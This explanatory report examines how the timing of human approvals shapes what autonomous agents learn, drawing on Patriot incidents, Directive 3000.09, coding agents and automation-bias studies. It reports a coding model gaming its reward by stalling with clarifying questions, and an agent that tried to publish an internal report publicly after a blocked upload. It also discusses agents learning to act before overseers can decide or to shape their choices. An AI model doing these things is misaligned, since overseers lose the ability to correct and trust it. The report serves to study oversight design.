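# How the timing of human authorization affects what autonomous agents learn

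## Human authorization, agent policies and the ways timing can enter training

Human authorization means making an autonomous agent's actions depend on a person's permission. An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal, such as an air-defense battery, a program that writes and runs code, or a mobile robot. Its overseer is the person who can approve, refuse, correct or stop those actions.

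Human overseers are slow compared with machines and usually have many decisions waiting, so they often give permission late, approve a dozen actions at once, or decide after looking for only a few seconds. Sometimes this just delays a job or lets a mistake through. But some agents learn from their overseers' decisions, and they may also learn from when those decisions are made and how hurriedly. Such an agent might learn preemptive action, which means acting so that the overseer's decision comes too late to matter. It might also learn choice shaping, which means influencing the decision through what the overseer sees, which options are offered, or when the request arrives. Approval timing can teach these habits only if human decisions, or simulations of them, enter the agent's training, and in many systems they do not.

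### Three arrangements

In an *approval gate*, the agent may not act until the overseer approves. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine, originally had one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the program asked the user by default before running a command or modifying a file. If the user was away, the work waited. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 an automated check would screen each action in place of the prompts, for new sessions on several subscription plans.

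In a *veto arrangement*, the agent acts unless the overseer stops it in time. The US Army's Patriot air and missile defense system offers both arrangements on one switch. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes them from more than 35 years of involvement with the system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode a human operator must authorize an engagement or Patriot will not fire. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort the missile in flight, so the *veto window*, the time between the announcement or start of an action and the point where nobody can stop it any longer, extends past the launch. (Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, has categories of its own.)

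Under *full autonomy*, no overseer makes decisions while the agent works. A simple example is the can-collecting office robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The robot decides, based on its battery charge, whether to search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or return to its base to recharge. People only hand it cans or rescue it when its battery dies.

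The name of an authorization arrangement does not reliably indicate how it works in practice. After a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders wanted a second look before any further shot. They had units put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. This was effectively an improvised approval gate, since nothing could fire until a person returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. A tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but the system engaged at once and destroyed a US Navy F-18. According to Hawley, the director either did not know or did not remember in the heat of the moment that this order would effectively be an order to fire.

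### Four things that "timing" can mean

*Approval latency* is the time between an agent's request and the overseer's answer. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force allowed Patriot to engage only when Air Force controllers specifically authorized the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this authorization, and Hawley says the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat.

The *time available to the overseer* is different from latency, although people often confuse the two. A request can sit in a queue for an hour and then get five seconds of attention. Its latency is long, but the overseer who reads it is under *time pressure*, meaning they have less time than a careful judgment needs. Time pressure is a plausible cause of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite other available evidence. In a veto arrangement, the time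 available can't exceed the veto window.

Authorization schemes also differ in the *number of actions per decision*. In *batching*, the overseer makes a single decision about several actions. Claude Code has a mild form of this, because the agent can present a plan for approval before it starts on the steps. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Batching may contribute to this gap, but a plan is also a different kind of text, and users may see more at stake in it.

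The last element is the *default*, meaning what happens if nobody answers. An approval gate blocks the action in that case, whereas a veto arrangement lets it proceed. Changing the default can therefore matter a great deal, even when the overseer, the latency and the information on the screen stay the same.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* divides the process into steps. At each step the agent receives a *state*, a description of its situation, and chooses an *action*. One step later it receives a numerical *reward* and a new state. The agent chooses according to its *policy*, which assigns a probability to every available action in every state. Reward is the main basis for changing the policy. *Introduction*, the textbook's opening chapter, explains that if an action is followed by low reward,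 training may change the policy to select a different action in that situation.

Training aims at the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. The *value* of a state is the average total G the agent gets if it starts there and follows its policy.

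Approval latency enters this formula as a delay before the reward. If a finished task earns a reward of 1 and waiting for permission delays it by ten steps, the delayed reward is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, with γ = 0.9, and about 0.90 with γ = 0.99. Any other ten-step delay would give the same numbers, because the calculation includes nothing about authority or permission. A designer can also penalize waiting directly. The textbook's example is a robot in a maze that receives −1 for every step before it escapes, which encourages it to get out quickly. If the same penalty applies while a request is pending, asking for permission reduces the agent's total reward, whether or not anyone intended that.

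Whether slow approval leads to heavier discounting depends largely on what counts as a step. The textbook allows steps to be arbitrary stages of decision making, with no fixed length in real time. If a designer counts "request sent, answer received" as a single step, the reward that follows is discounted equally whether approval takes an hour or a second.

The theory also does not treat the overseer as a special case. Under the textbook's rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. This includes the overseer's approval, which, like battery charge or a locked door, is something the agent's actions may make more or less likely. This modeling convention is not evidence about real agents, but it explains why both worries occur so readily to people who work with these models.

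### Changed outcomes and changed policies

When the Air Force took over authorization of Patriot's shots, the long path to a decision changed what the batteries could do. It did not change Patriot's engagement logic, which engineers had adapted from an older anti-missile system called Safeguard. Much of what people observe about late or hurried approval follows the same pattern. The timing changes the outcome without changing the system's rule for choosing actions, so no learning is needed to explain it.

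A fixed policy can react to delay, and this is easy to mistake for learning. Suppose a policy includes the rule "if no answer has come after a minute, ask again". An agent with that policy will send more repeat requests to a slow overseer than to a fast one, even if it has learned nothing from the delays. To show that timing changed the policy, an experimenter has to train agents under different timing and then compare them in identical situations.

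*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a counterfactual of this kind to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The corresponding question for approval timing is whether training would have produced a different policy if the overseer had answered after an hour instead of a second.

The phrase "human in the loop" obscures this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to separate traditions that have since merged. The human prevents unintended harm in the aviation tradition and authorizes consequential actions in the autonomous weapons tradition. Only the machine learning tradition also uses the human's responses as training data. An overseer can therefore prevent harm or authorize actions for years without affecting the policy.

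That seems to be usual for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, write that most deployed systems follow a "train-then-fix" pattern, in which developers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain only when performance degrades. Their examples include the Go program AlphaGo and controllers for stratospheric balloons. They argue that the field should abandon the pattern, so they have no motive to understate the exceptions. The main exceptions they discuss are a code-completion system and the system that the ride-sharing company Lyft uses to match drivers to riders.

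### Routes from a decision into training

Timing can enter training most directly when a product keeps learning from its users. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which the company gives users a version of the model, turns their responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it, and releases the result, as often as every five hours. Feedback currently arrives within an hour of a suggested edit, but the company expects longer gaps as agents take on longer tasks.

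Rewards from live use have already changed how often an agent consults the person in charge. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Training on that reward taught it to put off risky edits by asking too many clarifying questions. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of editing was falling and changed the reward. The problem came from what the reward counted, so this case is not evidence about the effect of slow answers.

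A simpler Cursor model, Tab, shows how timing could enter training in the same way. Tab suggests the next change to a developer's code, and the developer accepts by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training therefore favors showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above that threshold.

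RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to building a similar system, has the editor report a rejection whenever the user has not accepted a suggestion within ten seconds. Suppose this rule is combined with the reward rule above, and users would accept a particular suggestion 40% of the time, with half of those acceptances coming after the ten seconds are up. The suggestion's true average reward would be +0.15. But only 20% of cases would be logged as accepted, which would make the average −0.05, so training would push the model to withhold the suggestion. The cutoff would change the policy even though users' judgment had not changed, and it would penalize the suggestions that take longest to check. The case is invented, but both rules come from published designs.

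In retraining on logged approvals, human decisions accumulate before each update. Tab's cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours makes it a borderline case. In the freight-auditing system of *Trace2Policy* (2026), human auditors review every case as part of their normal work. Once five or more similar errors accumulate, a new round of changes begins, typically to one or two of the agent's written rules. As accuracy improves, high-confidence cases can skip review. Those cases then stop producing human decisions, so if the system made a mistake in one of them, the log would contain no correction.

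Logs can also lose information about time. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) studied how to rebuild a robot policy as if one user had never corrected it. The policy learns from its users' corrections as they come in. Replaying the remaining sessions in their original order produced the right policy. Mixing the same corrections together in a single pass did not, and on a delivery task the result missed the right policy by 1.30 times the noise floor. Order is different from delay, but the experiment shows that the same decisions can produce different policies depending on when each one enters training.

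Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that this route could favor whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. A tired overseer would approve quickly, developers would count the approval as a success, and retraining would then reinforce the approved behavior. The paper does not measure this effect.

**Simulation with a modeled overseer.** People are too slow to oversee millions of training steps, so researchers sometimes train a model to stand in for them. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, reviews a well-known case by Saunders and colleagues. A human first blocked an agent's catastrophic actions, a model then learned to imitate those interventions, and the agent continued training under the model. *GUIDE* likewise includes a module that learns a person's feedback patterns,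 which reduces the need for that person. In these setups, the designer determines the overseer's timing. Goecks notes that some of this work slows or pauses the task so that the human can intervene, which is sensible for safety but also means the agent doesn't learn under time pressure. An agent trained only with instant, tireless overseers has no chance to learn about slow ones. Simulating people realistically is also difficult. Cursor's developers found the user much harder to simulate than the computer, which is one reason they train on live use.

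**Human ratings before deployment.** Developers often train a general-purpose model on human judgments before its overseers start working with it. In a method by Christiano and colleagues that Goecks also reviews, a person sees two stretches of behavior and picks the better one, and those choices shape the policy. Language models are commonly trained on human feedback too. The eventual overseer's latency doesn't affect these ratings, but the raters' own hurry might. If rushed raters reward answers that look finished, the model could learn to produce such answers and keep doing so at an approval gate it never encountered in training, though this is conjecture.

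### Adaptation within a session

A language-model agent can also change its behavior without training, because its input before each action includes the record of the session so far. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code's automated check blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approvals. The alternative an agent finds is not always safe. In one session at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the check blocked it. The agent changed course within minutes, without any change to the model's weights, the numbers that training sets.

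Written memory makes this sort of adaptation last. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents with frozen weights that store lessons from feedback as written rules (when this situation arises, if the customer says this, take that action) and retrieve them for later tasks. Such an agent could stop asking a slow overseer for permission and still not be asking weeks later, even though its trained policy had not changed. One way to check whether the stored rules are responsible is to delete them, start a new session and see whether the agent asks for permission again.

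## What Directive 3000.09 says about human judgment and time

The US military has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), took effect in January 2023. It governs how the Pentagon designs, buys, tests and uses weapons that select targets or help a person select them. Its best-known requirement is that such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The operator, who runs the weapon, is usually its overseer.

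Several clauses in Directive 3000.09 concern time. Most of them either limit how long a weapon may act on its own or let officials skip a review in urgent cases. None gives the operator a minimum amount of time to make a judgment.

### How the directive classifies weapons

The categories depend mainly on who selects the targets. Once an operator activates an *autonomous weapon system*, it can choose and attack targets by itself. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

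Under the directive's definition of operator supervision, the operator can veto an engagement until the weapon does unacceptable damage, but the definition doesn't specify a number of seconds. If a weapon can do unacceptable damage two seconds after it picks a target, an operator with a working stop button has, on paper, two seconds to press it. One could argue that this weapon fails the definition because nobody can notice, understand and stop an engagement that quickly, so the operator has no real ability to intervene. The text supports that reading but doesn't require it.

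The semi-autonomous category is looser than an approval gate. The operator has to select the target, but the weapon may handle other functions, including "timing of when to fire". The approval can therefore come well before the shot, and no clause requires anyone to renew a selection after a set time. The operator can also select several targets with one decision, which is a restricted form of batching. The targets must belong to a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than a model of tank, but there is no cap on the group's size.

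Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, shows how such a selection can become outdated. In its example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander may have had plenty of time to think before approving the strike, but the approval was for a situation that no longer exists.

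The same weapon can also fall into different categories depending on how operators use it. Altius drones, made by the US defense company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by themselves. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said an operator must still make the final decision on each engagement. When officials decide what reviews a weapon needs under the directive, they treat it as autonomous if its makers intend it to act autonomously in any mode, even if it also has semi-autonomous modes.

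### The clauses that touch time

The directive's most direct rule about time requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will finish an engagement within a timeframe and geographic area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator before continuing. If nobody answers, the engagement stops, as it would at an approval gate. This is authorization in advance, within limits, but the directive lets the people using the weapon set the time limit, so a drone that searches for six hours and one that searches for ten minutes can both comply.

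Another time clause concerns a review by senior officials. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three officials must approve it again before the military puts it into use. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate levels of human judgment. The directive exempts from this review operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", provided the targets are materiel (roughly, equipment rather than people).

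The glossary doesn't define "time-critical" or "saturation". In ordinary military usage, a time-critical attack leaves little time for decisions, and a saturation attack involves more missiles or aircraft than the defenders can handle one by one. So the weapons whose operators are likely to have the least time are exempt from the review that checks whether operators can exercise judgment. There is a reasonable case for this exemption, because shooting down an incoming missile is easier to justify than attacking a person, the weapon stays close to what it protects, and waiting could kill the people it defends.

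The exemption still depends on the weapon identifying its target correctly. Patriot in automatic mode seems to qualify when it defends a base from missiles, and it was in that mode when a false missile track led it to destroy the F-18. An exempt weapon must also meet the directive's other requirements, including testing, a legal review and a design that allows appropriate judgment. Its developers are supposed to document why the exemption applies. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets, regardless of the speed or size of the attack.

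The directive's interface rules affect time less directly. The interface has to be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by making clear which actions the operator needs to take and which the system will take. The Patriot director in the F-18 incident needed that information. A clear interface helps an operator use a short veto window better, though it can't lengthen it.

The directive has no separate clause on loss of communications. It mentions "communications degradation" only in the glossary, which lists it with jamming and software errors as a possible cause of weapon failure. Designers have a general duty to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. By definition, an operator-supervised weapon must also let its operator intervene even if the weapon system fails. If degraded communications count as a cause of failure, then a supervised weapon arguably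 needs a way to preserve the operator's veto when the radio link is bad. The directive doesn't specify one, such as holding fire until contact returns.

An autonomous weapon without supervision has no such obligation. It may keep operating without contact as long as it stays within the intended time, area and other limits, so the decision to launch it may be the last one a human makes. The ability to operate without contact is much of the appeal of these weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that they could operate where communications are poor or absent and traditional systems might not work.

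The clause on urgency lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", when one of four senior officials asks. The time pressure is on the institution, which wants a weapon sooner, not on the operator who will use it. The duty to design for appropriate human judgment still applies after a waiver because it is in a different paragraph, but the senior officials no longer have to verify that the weapon meets it. The clause doesn't define "urgent" or set a deadline for a waived review. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

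Before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough for "timely correction" of any unintended behavior. The directive sets no numerical time limit for this either.

The directive also sets no maximum approval latency and no limit on how many targets one decision may cover or how many weapons one operator may supervise. The closest requirement is a check during the senior review before fielding, when officials must verify that the weapon's capabilities, interface, training and doctrine "have been demonstrated to allow" people to exercise appropriate judgment. Officials could demand a trial in which operators face decisions at a realistic pace, and reject a weapon whose operators can't keep up, but they don't have to. Exempt or waived weapons don't undergo this check.

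### When a weapon changes or learns

After a weapon's initial operational testing, its owners must test any further change to make sure it hasn't degraded critical safety features. The tests must identify new *operating states*, which the glossary defines as variables or vectors that reflect the status of the system. Each new or revised state gets its own additional tests. If the change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole system may need operational testing again.

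The clause refers to changes in general, and the Congressional Research Service names machine learning as one possible cause. On that reading, the directive allows a weapon to learn, including from its operators' decisions, but anything it learns counts as a modification that needs testing. A schedule like Cursor's, with releases only hours apart, would require almost continuous testing. That might be possible, since the directive calls for automated testing tools wherever feasible. Occasional retraining on logged decisions would fit the rules more easily.

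Retesting might miss an agent that has learned to leave its operator less time, depending on what the testers measure. For example, an air-defense weapon might alert its operator and then fire eight seconds later unless the operator stops it. After retraining, it fires five seconds after the alert. The stop button still works, and the weapon has no obviously new operating state. The new version would pass a test of the button, but it might fail a test that counted how often real operators managed to stop a mistaken shot. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation has a lot of discretion over which of these tests to require.

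A weapon that has already been through senior review needs another if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings come to "substantially differ" from those that officials approved, enough to put it outside the scope of the approval. The comparison is with the approved weapon, not the previous version, so many small updates could add up to a change that needs review even if no single update would, and someone would have to keep track of the total. The officials must also confirm that there is a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. If operators began approving nearly every request, that would arguably be a change in use.

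Public information doesn't establish whether any US weapon in service learns from its operators' decisions. The Congressional Research Service doesn't address the question, and notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. At a briefing in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. Congress now receives a report on the approval and deployment of these weapons, required annually through 2029. The idea that a fielded weapon might learn to act before its operator can decide is therefore conjecture that no public case confirms or refutes.

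Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, covers an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog. Officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects with AI capabilities don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. The directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the Pentagon's AI principles, so the finding raises some doubt about how closely weapons programs follow its rules, although it isn't evidence that anyone skipped retesting.

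### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, or systems that are not weapon systems. It also excludes mines, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually.

The exclusion of cyberspace matters because agents that learn from their users' decisions are known to exist in software. Cursor's coding models are civilian products, but an agent that attacks computer networks would have more in common with them than with a Patriot battery. It could use similar training methods and might complete an action before a person had finished reading about it. Directive 3000.09's requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment doesn't cover such an agent, though other policies may.

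Unarmed systems can affect a decision to use force by determining what the operator knows. A surveillance drone may choose where to point its camera, and a program may rank targets for an officer to approve. When these functions are part of a weapon, the directive covers them, since its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that cue targets to operators and prioritize selected targets. The same functions in a separate planning program might fall outside it. According to Just Security, it is unclear where the directive would place AI agents that draw up courses of action for commanders. This is a large gap for anyone worried about choice shaping.

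The gap already matters in practice. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026) relays reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran.

### "Appropriate levels" and "meaningful human control"

Human Rights Watch mainly objects that the directive doesn't explain what an appropriate level of human judgment is or who decides. It also thinks the 2023 revision softened the language around this standard. The 2012 version was meant to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimize failures. The 2023 version asks for measures that provide "sufficient confidence", a phrase that appears in it six times and never in the 2012 version. It also applies this weaker phrase to the time limit on engagements.

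US officials reply that the vagueness is deliberate. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the government called "appropriate" a "flexible term" and argued that the right level of judgment varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change" at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. He added that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

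Flexibility makes sense when the enemy controls the pace. A rule that operators must deliberate for at least 30 seconds would keep them from stopping a missile that arrives in 20. Patriot's removal from combat under the Air Force's authorization rule is a real example of this kind of drawback. A fixed minimum might also do little good in other situations, because an operator can wait 30 seconds without examining anything.

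Just Security lists the time available to engage among the factors that determine how much human judgment is appropriate. If this flexibility means that a shortage of time can justify less judgment, then making a weapon faster can lower the standard it has to meet. This is unavoidable for a battery under missile attack. But when a weapon is used offensively, the side that built and launched it often controls much of the pace, including how many targets the weapon handles at once and how long it waits for an answer. The directive doesn't distinguish time pressure imposed by an attacker from time pressure created by the weapon's design.

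Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic want a standard of "meaningful human control" instead. They would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and require meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons. They prefer "control" because it includes both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The difference matters when time is short, because an operator may correctly judge that a weapon has picked the wrong target but be too late to stop the missile.

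The 2023 revision removed several uses of the word "control", including one in a phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties. At the January 2023 briefing, an official said that this was for technical accuracy, and that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The Congressional Research Service explains that, in the US position, human judgment means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. A commander could therefore meet the requirement for human judgment hours before the weapon fires.

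The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is no easier to measure than "appropriate", and Just Security calls the two terms equally ambiguous. A treaty that used the phrase without further detail would not settle how many seconds an operator needs. Human Rights Watch concedes that the directive's exception for time-critical and saturation attacks "may be legitimate", so the two sides are closer on missile defense than their terms suggest. They disagree more about weapons that target people, and about whether any such weapon should be banned.

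Official statements can make the directive sound stricter than it is. A Defense Department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and cited Directive 3000.09. "In the loop" usually describes weapons that need an operator to select each target or group of targets. The directive doesn't require that, and it includes a category for weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, along with a procedure for approving them.

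### The pending update and the Senate bill

The directive may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, as the administration now calls the defense secretary, 90 days to update it and required a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no public report of a new version had appeared by early December. By law, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change and explain why it was made.

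The memorandum gives little guidance on how much time operators should have. It calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers to deployment, along with "rigorous oversight" and respect for the chain of command. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", but the definition doesn't specify how soon a correction must take effect. The memorandum is more concrete about learning. It requires contracts or other measures to prevent companies from materially modifying an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval, so a supplier could not secretly retrain a weapon's policy.

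Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He saw more value in a law that put humans at the center of decisions to use force. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved such language in its version of the fiscal year 2027 defense authorization bill.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the provisions would write the "appropriate levels" standard and the existing review process into law. They would also require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an engagement, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. If these requirements applied to every autonomous weapon, they would make a veto arrangement the legal minimum, which the directive doesn't do now. They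 could also be hard to reconcile with weapons meant to work without communications.

The bill would still not guarantee enough time to use these controls. According to NOTUS, it doesn't specify what human judgment would look like. Its record-keeping requirements might be more useful. Weapons would have to keep data on how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would maintain a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If those records included the times of alerts, decisions and shots, investigators could find out how long operators actually had to use the controls.

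The bill would also give more work to the office of the director of operational test and evaluation, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, was one of the senators behind the provisions. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly's amendment would effectively override any attempt to use the ordered update to remove humans from decisions about lethal force. The amendment would first have to survive the rest of the legislative process.

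### Larger fleets and the talks in Geneva

The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use many more autonomous systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials aim to nominate the command's leader by January 7, 2027 and have it operating at an initial level by October 1. The memo describes the command's mission in terms of speed, scale and cost.

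The command could affect how much time operators have for each decision. If the number of weapons grows faster than the number of supervisors, each supervisor will have less time per decision, even if the directive stays the same. The command may also influence doctrine and training, which will settle much of what "appropriate" means in practice. The Senate committee's own proposal for a robotics and autonomous systems command would make that command responsible for developing doctrine, which would be a natural place to set how many weapons one operator may supervise or how long a weapon should wait for an answer.

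Countries are unlikely to agree soon on an international rule to settle these matters. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. In November 2026 they again failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the compromise left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. Until countries agree on a rule, each military can decide how much time its operators need.

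## How time pressure changes an overseer's decisions

Since the 1990s, psychologists have run experiments that can help militaries work out how much time an operator needs. In most of them, a person does a task on a screen with help from an automated aid, and the experimenter controls when the aid is wrong and how long the person has to answer. People usually rely on the aid more when time is short. Whether their decisions get worse depends on how reliable the aid is and on whether one counts every decision or only those where the aid was wrong.

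### Automation bias and its two errors

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, divides automation bias into two errors. A *commission error* is following a machine's instruction without checking other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine failed to detect it. An overseer at an approval gate makes a commission error by approving a bad action because the agent recommended it. If the overseer instead has a veto, letting a bad action proceed because no alarm sounded is an omission error.

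Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft through eight trials of about eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed a marker on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

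People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for people without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. Users made these errors even though they guessed that the aid was right only about 82% of the time, below its true accuracy of 94%.

The aid still helped overall. Its users responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for people without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about six on the 12 where the aid failed. At those rates, an aid that failed on one event in five would have given no net benefit, although people might have trusted such an aid less.

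Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots airline-type cockpit scenarios. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the experimenters' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. The pilots also tended to remember expected cues that had not been there, which is a reason for caution about an overseer's own account of why they approved something.

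Experience only partly protects overseers from following wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

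*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Overseers of an agent that rarely errs might therefore be less likely to notice when it does.

Time pressure should matter more for some kinds of automation bias than for others. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people never look at contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A person with five seconds may not have time to look at the evidence. Extra time would give them that chance, but it will not necessarily help someone who has already seen the evidence and prefers the machine's answer.

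### When hurry raises reliance, and when reliance does harm

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened performance when it was unreliable.

Some simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose a person accepts the aid's answer unchecked in a share r of cases and decides alone in the rest. If the aid is right with probability a and the person with probability h, the share of correct decisions is

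ra + (1 − r)h.

Relying on the aid more often improves overall accuracy whenever the aid is more accurate than the overseer working alone. Time pressure usually lowers the overseer's own accuracy, so relying more on the aid can be a sensible response to it.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked 316 volunteers to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through sets of logical rules. The best medicine scored 1 and a workable but inferior one scored 0.5. Some volunteers received advice from an AI that averaged 0.70 on the same scale. Some volunteers saw no clock, while others saw a countdown that recommended 60 seconds per patient, although nothing happened if they ran over.

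Without AI, people's average score was 0.66 with no time pressure and 0.51 under time pressure. When an AI recommendation was on screen from the start, the drop was smaller, from 0.77 to 0.74. But people also caught fewer of the AI's mistakes under time pressure, following 59% of its wrong or inferior recommendations instead of 41%.

The second result matters more for an overseer. An overseer who approves everything will be right as often as the agent, which could be 95% of the time, but will never prevent an error. Studies that report only overall accuracy can make this oversight look good.

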